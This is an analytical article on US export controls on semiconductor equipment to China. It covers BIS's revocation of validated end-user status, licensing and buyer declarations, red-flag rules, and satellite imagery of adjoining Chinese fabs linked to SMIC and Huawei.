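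### Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel Dalian

SK Hynix's Wuxi fab joined the programme in 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an fab in 2013. When the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, BIS gave both companies a waiver so their Chinese factories could keep receiving equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025).

A year later, BIS moved the arrangement into the validated end-user programme. The rule, *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Federal Register, 2023), cleared the two fabs for every item under US jurisdiction except extreme-ultraviolet equipment and its specialised parts and technology. Samsung could use the items to make NAND, and SK Hynix could use them to make DRAM. BIS also exempted both fabs from the main restrictions on advanced memory production.

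That exemption limits what their experience can show about fab-specific controls. American officials needed to know that a tool at Xi'an had stayed at the address and was making memory. They did not need to establish whether it was on an advanced or a mature line, because both were lawful. The owner also had little reason to hide a tool in the building next door.

SK Hynix had bought the third fab, in Dalian, from Intel earlier in 2025, as Export Compliance Daily noted, but the list entry still read "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd" when BIS removed it. Companies must promptly report material changes to BIS, so officials may well have known about the sale. Anyone relying on the public list would have misidentified the owner, though the site was correct.

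BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that all three fabs would lose their status on 31 December. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities Owned by Samsung* (2025), BIS called the programme a "loophole" because it let certain foreign companies send chipmaking equipment to China without individual licences. BIS's rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), does not allege that any of the fabs misused equipment.

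"Loophole" is a fair description in that shipments to these fabs faced no scrutiny beforehand. It fits the arrangements after delivery less well, because the fabs had agreed to audits that ordinary Chinese buyers had not.

### Licences with caps

Suppliers to the three fabs now need licences. BIS expected about 1,000 more applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 495 hours in total, or just under 30 minutes per application. BIS says the licences allow the fabs to keep operating but cap their capacity and technology level.

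| | Validated end-user approval | Individual licences |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The fab | The supplier |
| Review before shipment | One review of the fab, its items and its addresses | A review of each application |
| Duration | Until BIS revokes it | A fixed term |
| Visits | On-site reviews that the fab agreed to in advance | Post-shipment verifications, within 180 days |
| What officers may examine | Compliance records and employees' accounts, as well as equipment | The equipment's location and use |

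BIS does not appear to have published a method for checking either cap. It probably relies mainly on the applications themselves. For example, it can approve a supplier's request to send a spare pump and refuse a request to send 20 additional etchers. Officials now see each request before the goods leave, which they did not under the old arrangement.

Controlling the equipment that enters a fab is an imperfect way to cap its output. Suppose a fab has 100 etchers that each process 20 wafers an hour, and replaces ten of them with models that process 30. The number of etchers stays the same, but their combined capacity rises from 2,000 wafers an hour to 2,100. If etching was the bottleneck, the fab can make 5 per cent more chips. It could also add Chinese-made tools outside US jurisdiction without applying to BIS.

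To check the capacity cap, BIS would need a baseline of installed tools and production, followed by regular access to the fab's records. To check the technology cap, it would need evidence of what the fab makes, such as the number of layers in its NAND chips. An ordinary post-shipment verification does not provide the information needed to check either cap. A licence condition requiring a verification also does not guarantee that one will happen. From fiscal 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment verification. Commerce did not allow GAO to publish how many of those verifications had been carried out.

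It is unclear whether the audit rights still apply, because China agreed to them for validated end users and the three fabs no longer have that status. BIS could make access to records a condition of the new licences, and Samsung and SK Hynix would have good commercial reasons to accept. American officials would presumably still need the Chinese ministry's permission to enter the fabs.

In the version of the regulations available in May 2026, the approved list no longer included any chipmaker's fab in China. The four Chinese entries belonged to AMD, Applied Materials, a Boeing composites business and the service arm of Lam Research, an American toolmaker. One of Lam's approved addresses was an office at the Dalian fab, so BIS can still ask to review Lam's records for items sent to that office, even though the fab itself is no longer in the programme.

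### Could a Chinese-owned fab make the same bargain?

Chinese chipmakers have been in the programme before. SMIC was among the first five companies, and BIS approved its fabs one by one. BIS later removed one of them, Cension, after a "material change" at SMIC, and added another by rule (BIS 2014). BIS's *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users* shows that two other Chinese chipmakers, Huahong Grace and CSMC, were in the programme by 2013.

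SMIC left the programme at its own request in December 2016, not because of any "activities of concern", according to BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Four years later BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing evidence that the company had dealings with China's military-industrial complex, as the law firm Thompson Hine reported in *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List* (2020). BIS did not say publicly when those dealings took place, and it is not known whether its officers ever audited SMIC, so the case is better evidence that a company's standing can change than that audits do not work.

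Ownership was already disputed in 2008. In his reply to GAO, Wall insisted that none of the first five companies was a "Chinese company". He described two as American subsidiaries, two as joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and the fifth, SMIC, as publicly traded in New York and Hong Kong. The US-China Business Council reported that one organisation had alleged that two of the five had ties to the Chinese military and that another shared an address with a company under US sanctions. Checking the address could not have settled that last complaint, because both companies were there, so an auditor would have needed to find out which of them controlled the equipment.

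A Chinese-owned fab would also have less to gain from accepting inspection. Samsung and SK Hynix received almost unlimited access to American tools for advanced memory, and both have large businesses outside China that a violation would put at risk. The programme's ordinary terms bar Chinese participants from using items for advanced chip production, so the two Korean companies needed a special exemption, which BIS is very unlikely to give to a Chinese-owned fab.

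That leaves mature fabs, which can already buy many tools without a licence. Approval would appeal to them because it could remove their suppliers' doubts about whether a sale needs one. An independent company with a single 28 nm fab might accept audits in exchange for that certainty. A company that also had a 7 nm building on the same campus would find it much harder to accept them, because auditors could not rule out transfers between the buildings without also inspecting the equipment in the 7 nm building, its most secret site.

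Beijing would have to agree as well. It agreed in 2009, when BIS was threatening to suspend a programme that already benefited several companies in China and had five more applications waiting. Companies in China can still apply under the regulations, but with no fabs left in the programme, the same threat would put little pressure on Beijing. The revocation has probably also made a new offer less persuasive, because three fabs had agreed to inspection and BIS withdrew what they received in return without publicly accusing them of breaking the terms.

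## Buyers' declarations and sellers' duty to know

No chipmaker's fab in China remains in the validated end-user programme, and US inspectors can ask to see a tool only in its first 180 days. For most of a tool's life, US rules therefore depend on what the buyer declared when ordering it and whether the seller had good reason to believe that declaration.

### One sale, from order to archive

Suppose an American company receives an order for a deposition tool from an unlisted Chinese chipmaker. The buyer says it will install the tool on a 28 nm line in Building A. The campus also has a Building B, which the buyer does not mention.

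The seller first classifies the tool. If it matches a description in the countrywide controls, the sale needs a licence regardless of which building the tool is for. In December 2024 BIS moved seven kinds of equipment out of that group, including certain etching, annealing and cleaning tools, because mature fabs have legitimate uses for them. Sellers can ship such tools to an unlisted mature fab without a licence, so they have to establish that the fab is mature.

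Next, the seller checks the buyer, its known owners and any intermediaries against the government's lists. This should catch a listed company that buys in its own name, but it does not reveal what an unlisted company makes.

The seller asks the buyer for an end-use statement. A useful one identifies the building, the process node and the products, and includes a promise not to move the tool or use it for advanced chips. A company name and street address are not enough, because the rule treats each building as a separate facility. Sellers generally draft these statements themselves, unlike the End-User Statements that accompany many licence applications, which China's Ministry of Commerce issues.

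The seller can then ship without a licence, apply for one, or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS can advise whether a particular buyer and use require a licence and whether it would probably grant one, but this advice does not oblige BIS to grant the licence later.

If the seller decides that no licence is necessary, it records that decision in an electronic export filing, which BIS expects to take about three minutes. The buyer's end-use statement stays in the seller's files. The seller must keep its export records for five years and produce them if BIS asks, but BIS may never see the statement unless it opens an inquiry. Researchers and journalists normally have no access to it. A chipmaking tool can run for 20 years or more, so the seller may lawfully discard the records while the tool is still in use.

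### What counts as knowing

The fab-specific rule depends on what the seller knows. Section 772.1 of the regulations defines knowledge to include both certainty that something is true and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The definition also covers "reason to know", so a seller cannot defend itself merely by saying that nobody told it outright.

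In the deposition tool example, the seller plainly has knowledge if the buyer's manager mentions that the machine is for 7 nm wafers. It probably has knowledge if its own installation plans place the tool in Building B, even if the sales department never looked at them, because BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole company. Telling sales staff not to ask about Building B would also count against the seller. But if the buyer's statement is plausible and the seller has no information contradicting it, the seller probably lacks knowledge, even if the statement is a lie.

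BIS's general guidance for exporters, *Know Your Customer*, supports that conclusion. Under it, an exporter has no duty to verify what a customer has told it unless there is a warning sign or a specific rule requires it.

The fab-specific rule is stricter, because a seller of chipmaking equipment needs a licence even if it cannot tell whether a fab is advanced. The seller therefore needs some basis for treating Building A as mature. The buyer's declaration is the easiest one to obtain, so the rule makes it more important, although it is no more reliable than before.

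A seller's knowledge matters less when the buyer is on the Entity List, because BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed sale even if the seller made an honest mistake. The maximum penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction. For Applied Materials in 2026, that maximum was $252 million.

The seller's liability also depends on what it knew when it acted. Suppose the chipmaker truthfully declares Building A in March and moves the tool to Building B in October. The seller did nothing wrong in March. The chipmaker has made an unlicensed transfer, but US authorities can do little to punish a company in China beyond cutting off its supplies. If the seller learns of the move and repairs the tool anyway, it may itself violate the regulations, which forbid servicing an item with knowledge that it was transferred unlawfully.

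### When something looks wrong

A "red flag", in BIS's terms, is a fact suggesting that an item may be going to a forbidden user or use. It does not ban the sale, but the seller can no longer simply take the customer's word. The seller has to ask questions, consider the answers together with everything else it knows, and decide whether they explain the red flag. If they do, it may go ahead and should record why. Otherwise, it must stop or take the matter to BIS. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew about the forbidden use.

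BIS added eight warning signs in December 2024, most of them directly relevant to fabs.

| No. | Warning sign | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A mature fab orders equipment designed for advanced chips that it should not need | A 28 nm fab orders an etcher built for the newest transistors |
| 21 | The final owner or user is unclear | A trading company with no factory orders a tool that the seller would normally install |
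| 22 | It is unclear whether an item had the licence it needed | A fab wants repairs to a second-hand tool with no export papers |
| 23 | A third party has altered a tool for a more advanced use | A fab wants help with a scanner that another company has upgraded |
| 24 | A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company | The engineer who ran a listed company's production line now runs the new customer's |
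| 25 | A new customer wants something designed for a company that is now listed | A start-up orders process chambers made to a listed chipmaker's specification |
| 26 | A foreign-made tool of certain types contains a chip | A Korean deposition tool has a processor in its control unit |
| 27 | The destination is physically connected to a building that makes advanced chips | A tunnel joins the 28 nm building to a 7 nm building |

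Sign 26 concerns jurisdiction, because a chip inside a foreign tool may bring the whole machine under US rules. Signs 24 and 25 cover new companies that take over a listed company's work. They suit chipmaking well because toolmakers often know their customers' engineers personally and adapt machines to a particular process, so a seller could recognise an old customer's specification even if the name on the order is new.

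Sign 20 comes closest to describing an order that does not fit the declared production, but it works only for specialised equipment. A 28 nm fab has good reason to order a 1980i scanner or an ordinary cleaning tool, so the type of machine would not raise suspicion. None of the eight signs mentions quantity. If a 28 nm fab needed ten etchers for its planned output and ordered 25, each machine would suit the line and only the total would look odd. BIS could argue that a seller who noticed the excess had reason to know that some of the etchers were for another building. But the fab could split the order between two or three toolmakers, and each would see a reasonable number.

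Sign 27, which applies to "a bridge, tunnel, or other connection", is unusual because the seller cannot clear it by questioning the customer. Only an advisory opinion from BIS can clear it, though BIS still relies on the seller to find out about the connection. The sign doesn't cover wafers that workers carry between unconnected buildings in sealed containers, although a seller who learned of this would have good reason to ask about it.

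### Reports on one restricted fab

The Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF) exception lets suppliers send older equipment to one listed company, Wuhan Xinxin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the bureau thought the company might move into advanced production.

The notice due 45 days before shipment must give the fab's name and address, a description of the item, its price and the expected shipping date. It gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about six weeks to step in, though it is not a request for permission. The supplier also enters the code C72 in the export filing, according to BIS's *New BIS License Type C72* (2024). Officials can use the code to pick these shipments out of millions of others.

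A supplier that sends its notice on 2 March 2026, for example, may ship the tool from 16 April. If it finishes installing the tool on 1 June, it must report the date and address to BIS by 1 July. On 1 February 2027 it must report that it has confirmed the fab is not using the tool to make advanced chips. It must repeat this report every February while it services the equipment, and for at least five years after the last service. If it learns that the fab has switched the tool to advanced production, it must tell BIS within one business day.

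The supplier must not use the exception to send parts for installing, maintaining or repairing the more restricted kinds of equipment that the fab already owns. Compliance could be hard to check, because the same pump or valve may fit both an older tool and a restricted one a few metres away.

The resulting record has gaps. The rule requires the installation report to give only the fab's address, which may not identify the building, and it does not prescribe how the supplier should confirm what the tool is making. BIS estimated that each confirmation would take five minutes to submit, which is enough time to complete a form but much less than a proper check of production records would take. If the supplier simply asks the fab and passes on its answer, the yearly confirmation still relies on the buyer's word.

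### Letters that tell suppliers to stop

BIS can also remove doubt about what a company knows by sending it an "is-informed" letter, a notice that certain exports to a particular buyer or place need a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. The company then cannot make those exports without a licence, however convincing the customer's assurances are.

BIS used such a letter for SMIC in September 2020, three months before it put the company on the Entity List. BIS wrote that exports to SMIC posed an unacceptable risk of "diversion to a military end use", according to Caixin's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China’s Top Chipmaker* (2020). American companies then needed licences to send SMIC certain products. In 2022, BIS wrote to the American toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to restrict shipments to advanced facilities in China. Those restrictions later became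 rules for the whole industry, as The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* recounts.

The same three companies received letters in April 2026 about Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The letters restricted tools and materials bound for two of its plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). BTW Media, a technology news site, identified the plants as Fab 6 in Shanghai and Fab 8A, which was still under construction. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described the measure as an immediate ban on sales to "several facilities" belonging to Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. BIS has not published the letters, so outsiders must rely for their scope on press accounts, which do not entirely agree.

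Reuters had reported in March that Huali began research on 7 nm chips at Fab 6 in 2025. The company planned to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. If the report was right, Fab 6 may have become an advanced facility well before the letters went out, because the fab-specific rule covers research fabs that make even small numbers of advanced chips. Suppliers that had relied on declarations of mature production would have had no reason to stop supplying the fab until they learned of the change, but the March report should have prompted them to ask about it.

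The fab-specific rule covers buildings where advanced production occurs, so it is awkward to apply to a building that has not yet made a wafer. BIS can also use a letter to stop equipment before the owner installs it. The inclusion of Fab 8A, if BTW Media is correct, is an example.

A letter binds only the companies that receive it. Foreign competitors may be able to take over the business, and so may the recipients' own factories abroad if the restriction does not cover their products. American toolmakers build equipment in several countries, including Malaysia, and a critic quoted in Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China’s Hua Hong* said the measure had to cover shipments from overseas subsidiaries "for it to have any impact". Letters also do not affect tools that suppliers have already delivered. They are good evidence that BIS has suspicions about a building,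 but BIS does not have to publish its reasons, and its suspicions do not establish where any particular tool is.

### Licences to supply SMIC

When a sale needs a licence, officials see the buyer's declaration before the tool ships and can attach conditions to the licence. SMIC is the most important case for judging how they have used that power, because it runs both mature and advanced fabs and has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

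In October 2025, the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published data from two unnamed toolmakers on licence applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates.

| Outcome | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 (56%) | 39 (59%) |
| Denied | 22 (11%) | 5 (8%) |
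| Returned without action | 32 (16%) | 13 (20%) |
| Still pending | 32 (16%) | 9 (14%) |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 149, or about 85 per cent, of the 176 applications that it either approved or denied. These figures are for applications, not machines, and a single licence might cover anything from a box of spare parts to a whole row of tools.

The approvals followed from the policy that BIS adopted when it listed SMIC. BIS presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below and considered everything else case by case. A tool that works equally well at 28 nm and 7 nm is not uniquely required for either, so it got the more lenient case-by-case review, even though the location of such tools matters most. The committee thought it very likely that the approved items were not advanced equipment, but its data did not show what they were.

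The committee did not report whether any of the licences tied equipment to a particular building. The toolmaker with 66 applications usually named many SMIC affiliates in a single application. Each licence could have set separate addresses and limits for each affiliate, as some licences for China have in the past, but an approval covering a dozen affiliates does not by itself show which of them received a machine. Without seeing the licence conditions, it is impossible to tell whether BIS was controlling where SMIC put the tools or only which tools it could buy.

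The Biden administration granted an average of about 525 licences a year for listed companies over four years, a practice that the current leadership of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls "rubber-stamping". BIS granted 16 between April and December 2025, an annual rate of about 21, and says these were only for unusual situations, such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries.

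The change is large, although "rubber-stamping" is only partly fair to the SMIC decisions. Across the two toolmakers, BIS had denied, returned or left pending 43 per cent of the applications, but it approved most of those on which it made a final decision. The count of new licences also does not show how much suppliers were still shipping under older ones. Refusing almost every application keeps new licensed tools out of both SMIC's mature and advanced fabs, so their exact destination matters less. The refusals do not affect tools that an unlisted company can buy without a licence. For those, BIS still depends on the buyer's declaration and the seller's judgement.

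### Legal cover or reasonable care

Critics of this arrangement, often called self-certification, regard the end-use statement as legal cover. If the buyer lies convincingly, the seller keeps the revenue and has a signed document to show that it acted in good faith. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that Chinese companies cooperate to get around the controls even without formal corporate links, and that a buyer can divert a tool bought for mature production to another fab. It wants BIS to apply the knowledge standard more aggressively, so that companies cannot escape responsibility by selling through a middleman. It also wants Congress to reward whistleblowers and wants sellers to inspect the fabs they supply.

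The committee's figures for Lam Research show how sales can shift to companies before they are restricted. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggested that Lam may have redirected sales to new companies taking over the restricted companies' role. BIS listed some of these new companies in December 2024. The figures fit that explanation, but they do not show what Lam knew about these customers at the time or where any of the tools went.

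All five toolmakers the committee studied told it that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not set out to examine whether the companies had obeyed the law, and it alleged no violation. Its report is therefore evidence about who bought the tools, but it neither confirms nor undermines the toolmakers' claims about compliance.

A seller's ability to check on its customers is also limited. A toolmaker can turn down an order, but it has no right to search a customer's campus, question its staff or read the contracts between its shareholders. It might not learn that a customer has moved a machine or started processing different wafers on it. BIS has intelligence reports that companies lack. It has put some makers of advanced chips on the Entity List, partly to help sellers identify them, but sellers must still research other fabs themselves.

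That defence is weaker for toolmakers than for sellers of simpler goods. Toolmakers normally know who will use their machines, because they customise and install them, and this is the basis for BIS's warning sign about distributors. A company that has planned the installation should at least know which building the tool first went into. But it also has a strong commercial reason to accept a reassuring answer. A seller that asks awkward questions may lose the order to a less inquisitive competitor, and Chinese customers provided $38 billion of the five toolmakers' revenue in fiscal 2024, or 39 per cent of the total.

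Sellers sometimes take difficult cases to the government. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024. BIS had approved none of these applications when the committee reviewed them. The committee criticised ASML for trying to maintain equipment at fabs linked to Huawei, but the applications also gave American officials a chance to refuse before either company was listed. The applications covered only part of ASML's business with the two chipmakers, since most of its exports from the Netherlands did not need American permission.

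## What images and site plans show about adjoining fabs

Anyone can buy satellite images of a Chinese fab campus, though outsiders cannot see toolmakers' sales files or enter the cleanrooms. The best-known attempt to use such images is *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. They combined pictures of fab sites with what they knew of the companies' ties. They found three places where a fab on the Entity List stood beside one that could still import most Western tools, and said the search took "trivial time".

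The three want much tighter controls, and they present the sites as part of a scheme to evade existing controls. Their images are good evidence that listed and unlisted fabs stand side by side, but much weaker evidence that these fabs share equipment.

### Three pairs of neighbours

At one SMIC site, a wafer bridge connects two buildings. According to Patel and colleagues, one building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic, while the other could import a wide range of tools because it was said to run only older processes. Their text names neither building, so readers can't look up the buildings' present status from the study alone.

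At the second site, in Shenzhen, the start-up Pengjin High-Tech was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a logic chipmaker with close ties to Huawei. PXW had been on the Entity List since December 2022. Pengjin was not listed, and its declared product was chips made of gallium nitride, a material used mainly for power and radio components. An order from Pengjin for an etcher designed for the newest logic transistors would not fit that product.

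Before PXW was listed, Light Reading's *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?* reported that the company would start at 28 nm and that Huawei would probably buy most of its output. By February 2026, PXW had become a key base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a republished Nikkei Asia report. A new fab's first announced node is therefore a poor guide to what it will make a few years later.

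The third site had a SMIC plant and a new fab belonging to Pensun, which also appears in documents as PST, PXX and Shenzhen Pengxinxu. Pensun was not on the Entity List when the study came out on 28 October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it on 2 December. The study may have contributed to the listing, but Bloomberg had already named Pensun as a possible target for sanctions earlier that year, in a story that the South China Morning Post ran as *Tech war*.

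| Site | Listed neighbour | Other fab in October 2024 | Latest known position of the other fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's linked buildings | SMIC, since December 2020 | Could import many tools for older processes | BIS has treated linked buildings as one facility since December 2024 |
| PXW and Pengjin | PXW, since December 2022 | Unlisted | Still unlisted in November 2025 |
| SMIC and Pensun | SMIC, since December 2020 | Unlisted | Listed since December 2024 |

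Pengjin was not among the 140 organisations that BIS listed along with Pensun. Almost a year later, Chris McGuire's written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), included a table of unlisted companies that he considered a concern. One was "Jing Peng Hi-Tech", which is probably Pengjin under another spelling. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, added that Huawei's unlisted fabs often stood across the street from listed ones.

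BIS said it listed Pensun because of the risk that the company would help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China. It did not allege that Pensun had passed any tools to SMIC. Pensun may still receive some supplies, because BIS presumes it will refuse licences for more sensitive equipment but considers other items case by case. The listing also does not affect tools that Pensun already had. It probably had many, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found that it was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

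Fabs can be neighbours for innocent reasons. They need large supplies of electricity, very pure water and specialised gases, so a city has good reason to put them in one district. They may also share an owner. The committee reported that a municipal investment company, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, owned both PXW and Pensun. A common owner could make it easier for fabs to share tools, but it would also explain why they are close together even if they shared nothing. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not necessarily apply to fabs with a common owner, because it covers companies owned by listed businesses, and the common owner may be unlisted.

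### How a wafer bridge works

In a modern fab, wafers travel in sealed carriers that usually hold 25 each. Small vehicles on ceiling rails lower each carrier onto a tool's loading port and collect it when the tool has finished. The fab's software tracks which step each batch needs next and sends its carrier to a free tool that can perform it.

A wafer bridge extends this system to a second building through an enclosed corridor with the same kind of rail, so the wafers never leave clean conditions. The software can then treat the tools in both buildings as one pool. Patel and colleagues write that, for production purposes, the two buildings form a continuous cleanroom and are "effectively one fab".

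Suppose Building A is a 28 nm fab and Building B makes 7 nm chips. Each 7 nm wafer needs 60 scanner exposures, 30 for fine patterns and 30 for coarse upper layers that any 28 nm line could print. Building B's scanners can make 30,000 exposures a day, enough for 500 wafers. If the wafers cross the bridge to Building A for their coarse layers, Building B's scanners can print the fine layers of 1,000 wafers a day. The company would then have enough lithography capacity to double its 7 nm output, using 30,000 exposures a day from Building A's scanners.

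None of the scanners in Building A has moved. An officer who visited would find each serial number in the declared building, and a tracking device would report the correct location for years. Even the pattern on the scanner might raise no suspicion, because it would be no finer than the patterns on a 28 nm chip. To detect the sharing, the officer would need the fab's record of where each batch of wafers had been.

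US rules probably still treat this as a violation, because a change of end use can count as an in-country transfer even if the tool hasn't moved. Checking the tool's location cannot detect that change.

Two lines can share tools only if they use wafers of the same size. Advanced chips are made only on 300 mm wafers, so a fab equipped for 200 mm wafers would be of little use to a neighbour making them. BIS's licensing policy for SMIC reflects this. Since December 2024, BIS has presumed it will refuse licences for SMIC's parent company, but it reviews applications case by case for items used to process 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm fab.

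Engineers also have to test each tool for each process it will run, and prevent materials used in one product from contaminating another. The finest layers are the hardest to share, because successive exposures line up best when the wafer returns to the same scanner. A bridge is therefore most useful for cleaning, heating, inspection and coarser patterning. The tools for these steps are often the ones a mature fab can buy most easily.

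A company might also build a bridge for lawful reasons. Chipmakers outside China link the phases of large fabs too, to balance the workload between them or share measuring equipment. A series of dated images could establish when the SMIC bridge was built, which would help to show its purpose. If it was there before October 2022, SMIC cannot have designed it to get round the fab-specific rule, though it could still have used it that way afterwards.

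When the study appeared, it was fair to criticize regulators for treating the two SMIC buildings as separate. Five weeks later, BIS introduced a warning sign about physical links, which largely addressed that criticism for new orders but did not remove any tools already installed in Building A's real counterpart.

### Moving a tool or storing it first

A company can also move the tool itself. This leaves an empty space in Building A and an extra machine in Building B, which a full inventory of both buildings would reveal. Reinstalling a large tool interrupts production, so this is slower and more conspicuous than sending wafers across a bridge. However, it does not require a bridge, since a truck could take the tool from Pengjin to PXW or to a fab in another province.

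The third route is for a company to have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab it likes, which Patel and colleagues consider easier still. Storage is not suspicious in itself, since a tool may arrive months before its cleanroom is ready. But if the tool then goes to a fab other than the declared one, the declaration is wrong from the first day of use.

An early inspection could fail to catch a tool being installed in the wrong building. Suppose an officer visits a warehouse within the 180 days allowed in China and finds an etcher still in its crate, with the right serial number and a credible plan to install it in Building A. The officer has confirmed only that the etcher was delivered. If the company installs it in Building B after the 180 days, its absence may leave no visible gap in Building A. Installation records would be the best evidence of where it went,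 particularly if the toolmaker's own staff installed it. For a second-hand machine bought from a dealer, the original maker might have no such record.

These differences affect which remedy would work. A reliable location device could reveal that a tool had been moved, or sent from storage to the wrong fab, but it would not detect wafers crossing a bridge between buildings. Treating linked buildings as one facility would address transfers across the bridge, but not transport by truck.

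### SMIC's newer fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin

Outsiders also doubt the declared node at sites beyond the three in the 2024 study. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*, SMIC announced four large fabs capable of 28 nm production after Washington restricted its advanced work: Jingcheng in Beijing, Lingang in Shanghai, Xiqing in Tianjin, and another in Shenzhen. The Beijing fab fell one or two quarters behind schedule because of what SMIC called "bottleneck equipment".

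McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin fabs were still unlisted. He said that evidence suggested they were "actively pushing technology and production well below the 28nm threshold", and that unlisted SMIC companies posed a significant risk of diverting equipment to listed ones.

McGuire's former jobs make him a well-informed witness, but his testimony does not describe his evidence. His wording also leaves open whether the fabs are legally advanced. US controls on logic start at 16/14 nm, so a 20 nm line with flat transistors could fit his description and still count as mature. If the fabs had reached 14 nm or 7 nm, the fab-specific rule would apply to them whether or not the companies were listed.

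Later reporting gives McGuire some support on Beijing. Three people told Nikkei Asia that Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, had helped its plants there repeat the approach SMIC used for 7 nm chips in Shanghai. KrASIA reported that another source, an executive, said SMIC did not explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced. But SMIC has several plants in Beijing, including older ones that have been on the Entity List for years, and the report does not identify which were involved. It therefore does not establish that Jingcheng makes 7 nm chips. It also offers no comparable detail about Lingang or Xiqing.

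Similar company names also make the fabs harder to tell apart. In a March 2026 stock exchange filing, SMIC named three subsidiaries that run its newer fabs: Semiconductor Manufacturing Beijing Corporation, Semiconductor Manufacturing Oriental Corporation and Semiconductor Manufacturing Tianjin-Xiqing Corporation. The Entity List has long included Semiconductor Manufacturing International (Beijing) Corporation, whose name differs from the first of these only by the word "International" and the brackets. A seller who checks names carelessly could mistake a listed company for an unlisted one, and an investigator who finds "SMIC Beijing" on a document may not know which fab it refers to.

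If listed companies own at least half of these subsidiaries, the Affiliates Rule would bring them under the restrictions once its suspension ends. BIS has extended that suspension once, from November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and could do so again. If the rule did cover the subsidiaries, the declared node would matter less for new purchases, but this would not show what the fabs had been making in the meantime.

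### Disagreement over who runs the Guanlan fabs

Images published since the study have made the construction around Huawei easier to follow. Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes Planet Labs satellite images, first published in the Financial Times, of the Guanlan district of Shenzhen in 2022 and April 2025. Three new semiconductor plants had appeared there by the second date. The newspaper attributed one to Huawei and the others to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and SwaySure, a memory chipmaker. Pensun and PXW were to operate further plants in the area.

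Other observers disputed who was running the fabs. Sources told Digitimes that the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. Digitimes also cited a satellite analysis by The Elec, a Korean trade publication, which suggested that SwaySure ran three fabs. Nobody appears to dispute that the buildings exist, but images of their roofs cannot establish who operates them.

Company registers may not settle it either. SiCarrier's entry names the same Shenzhen investment company as its sole owner, as Sinocities' *China's chip cities* points out, and does not mention Huawei. But BIS's Entity List gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. The alias is informative because BIS can draw on non-public intelligence, but outsiders cannot check the basis for the government's conclusion.

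Export controls can depend as much on who operates a fab as on where it is. A seller might be free to supply an independent company at a particular plant but need a licence if Huawei is the real user. Neither a satellite image nor an ownership record is enough to tell these cases apart.

### What an image can and cannot establish

| Question | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|
| Are two fabs next to each other? | High |
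| Does a bridge connect them? | High for the structure, low for what it carries |
| When did construction take place? | High, if there are enough dated images |
| Is the fab operating? | Moderate, from cooling equipment, gas tanks, power supply and traffic |
| Who operates it? | Low without other evidence |
| Which tools are inside, and where? | None |
| What is a particular tool making? | None |

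Roofs are the main obstacle, because no satellite camera, however sharp, can photograph a machine inside a closed building. The sharpest commercial satellites show about 30 centimetres of ground in each pixel, which is also far too coarse to read a serial number. Wafer bridges have roofs too, and from above one can resemble a covered walkway or a pipe duct, so an analyst needs building plans, interior photographs or a witness to be confident that it carries wafers. A finished tunnel might not be visible at all, although images taken during construction could show the trench.

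Utilities help show whether a fab is running and roughly how large it is, but they are less useful for judging its node. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips without extreme-ultraviolet scanners, using many of the same types of machine as a 28 nm line and running each wafer through more steps. A large electricity supply could therefore mean modest production at 7 nm or high production at 28 nm.

A chipmaker can introduce a new process in an existing cleanroom without changing anything a satellite can see. For example, Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali reportedly began 7 nm work at Fab 6 in Shanghai in 2025, which became public in March 2026 because people with knowledge of it spoke to Reuters. Reuters could not determine how the company had done it or which major equipment suppliers were involved, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*.

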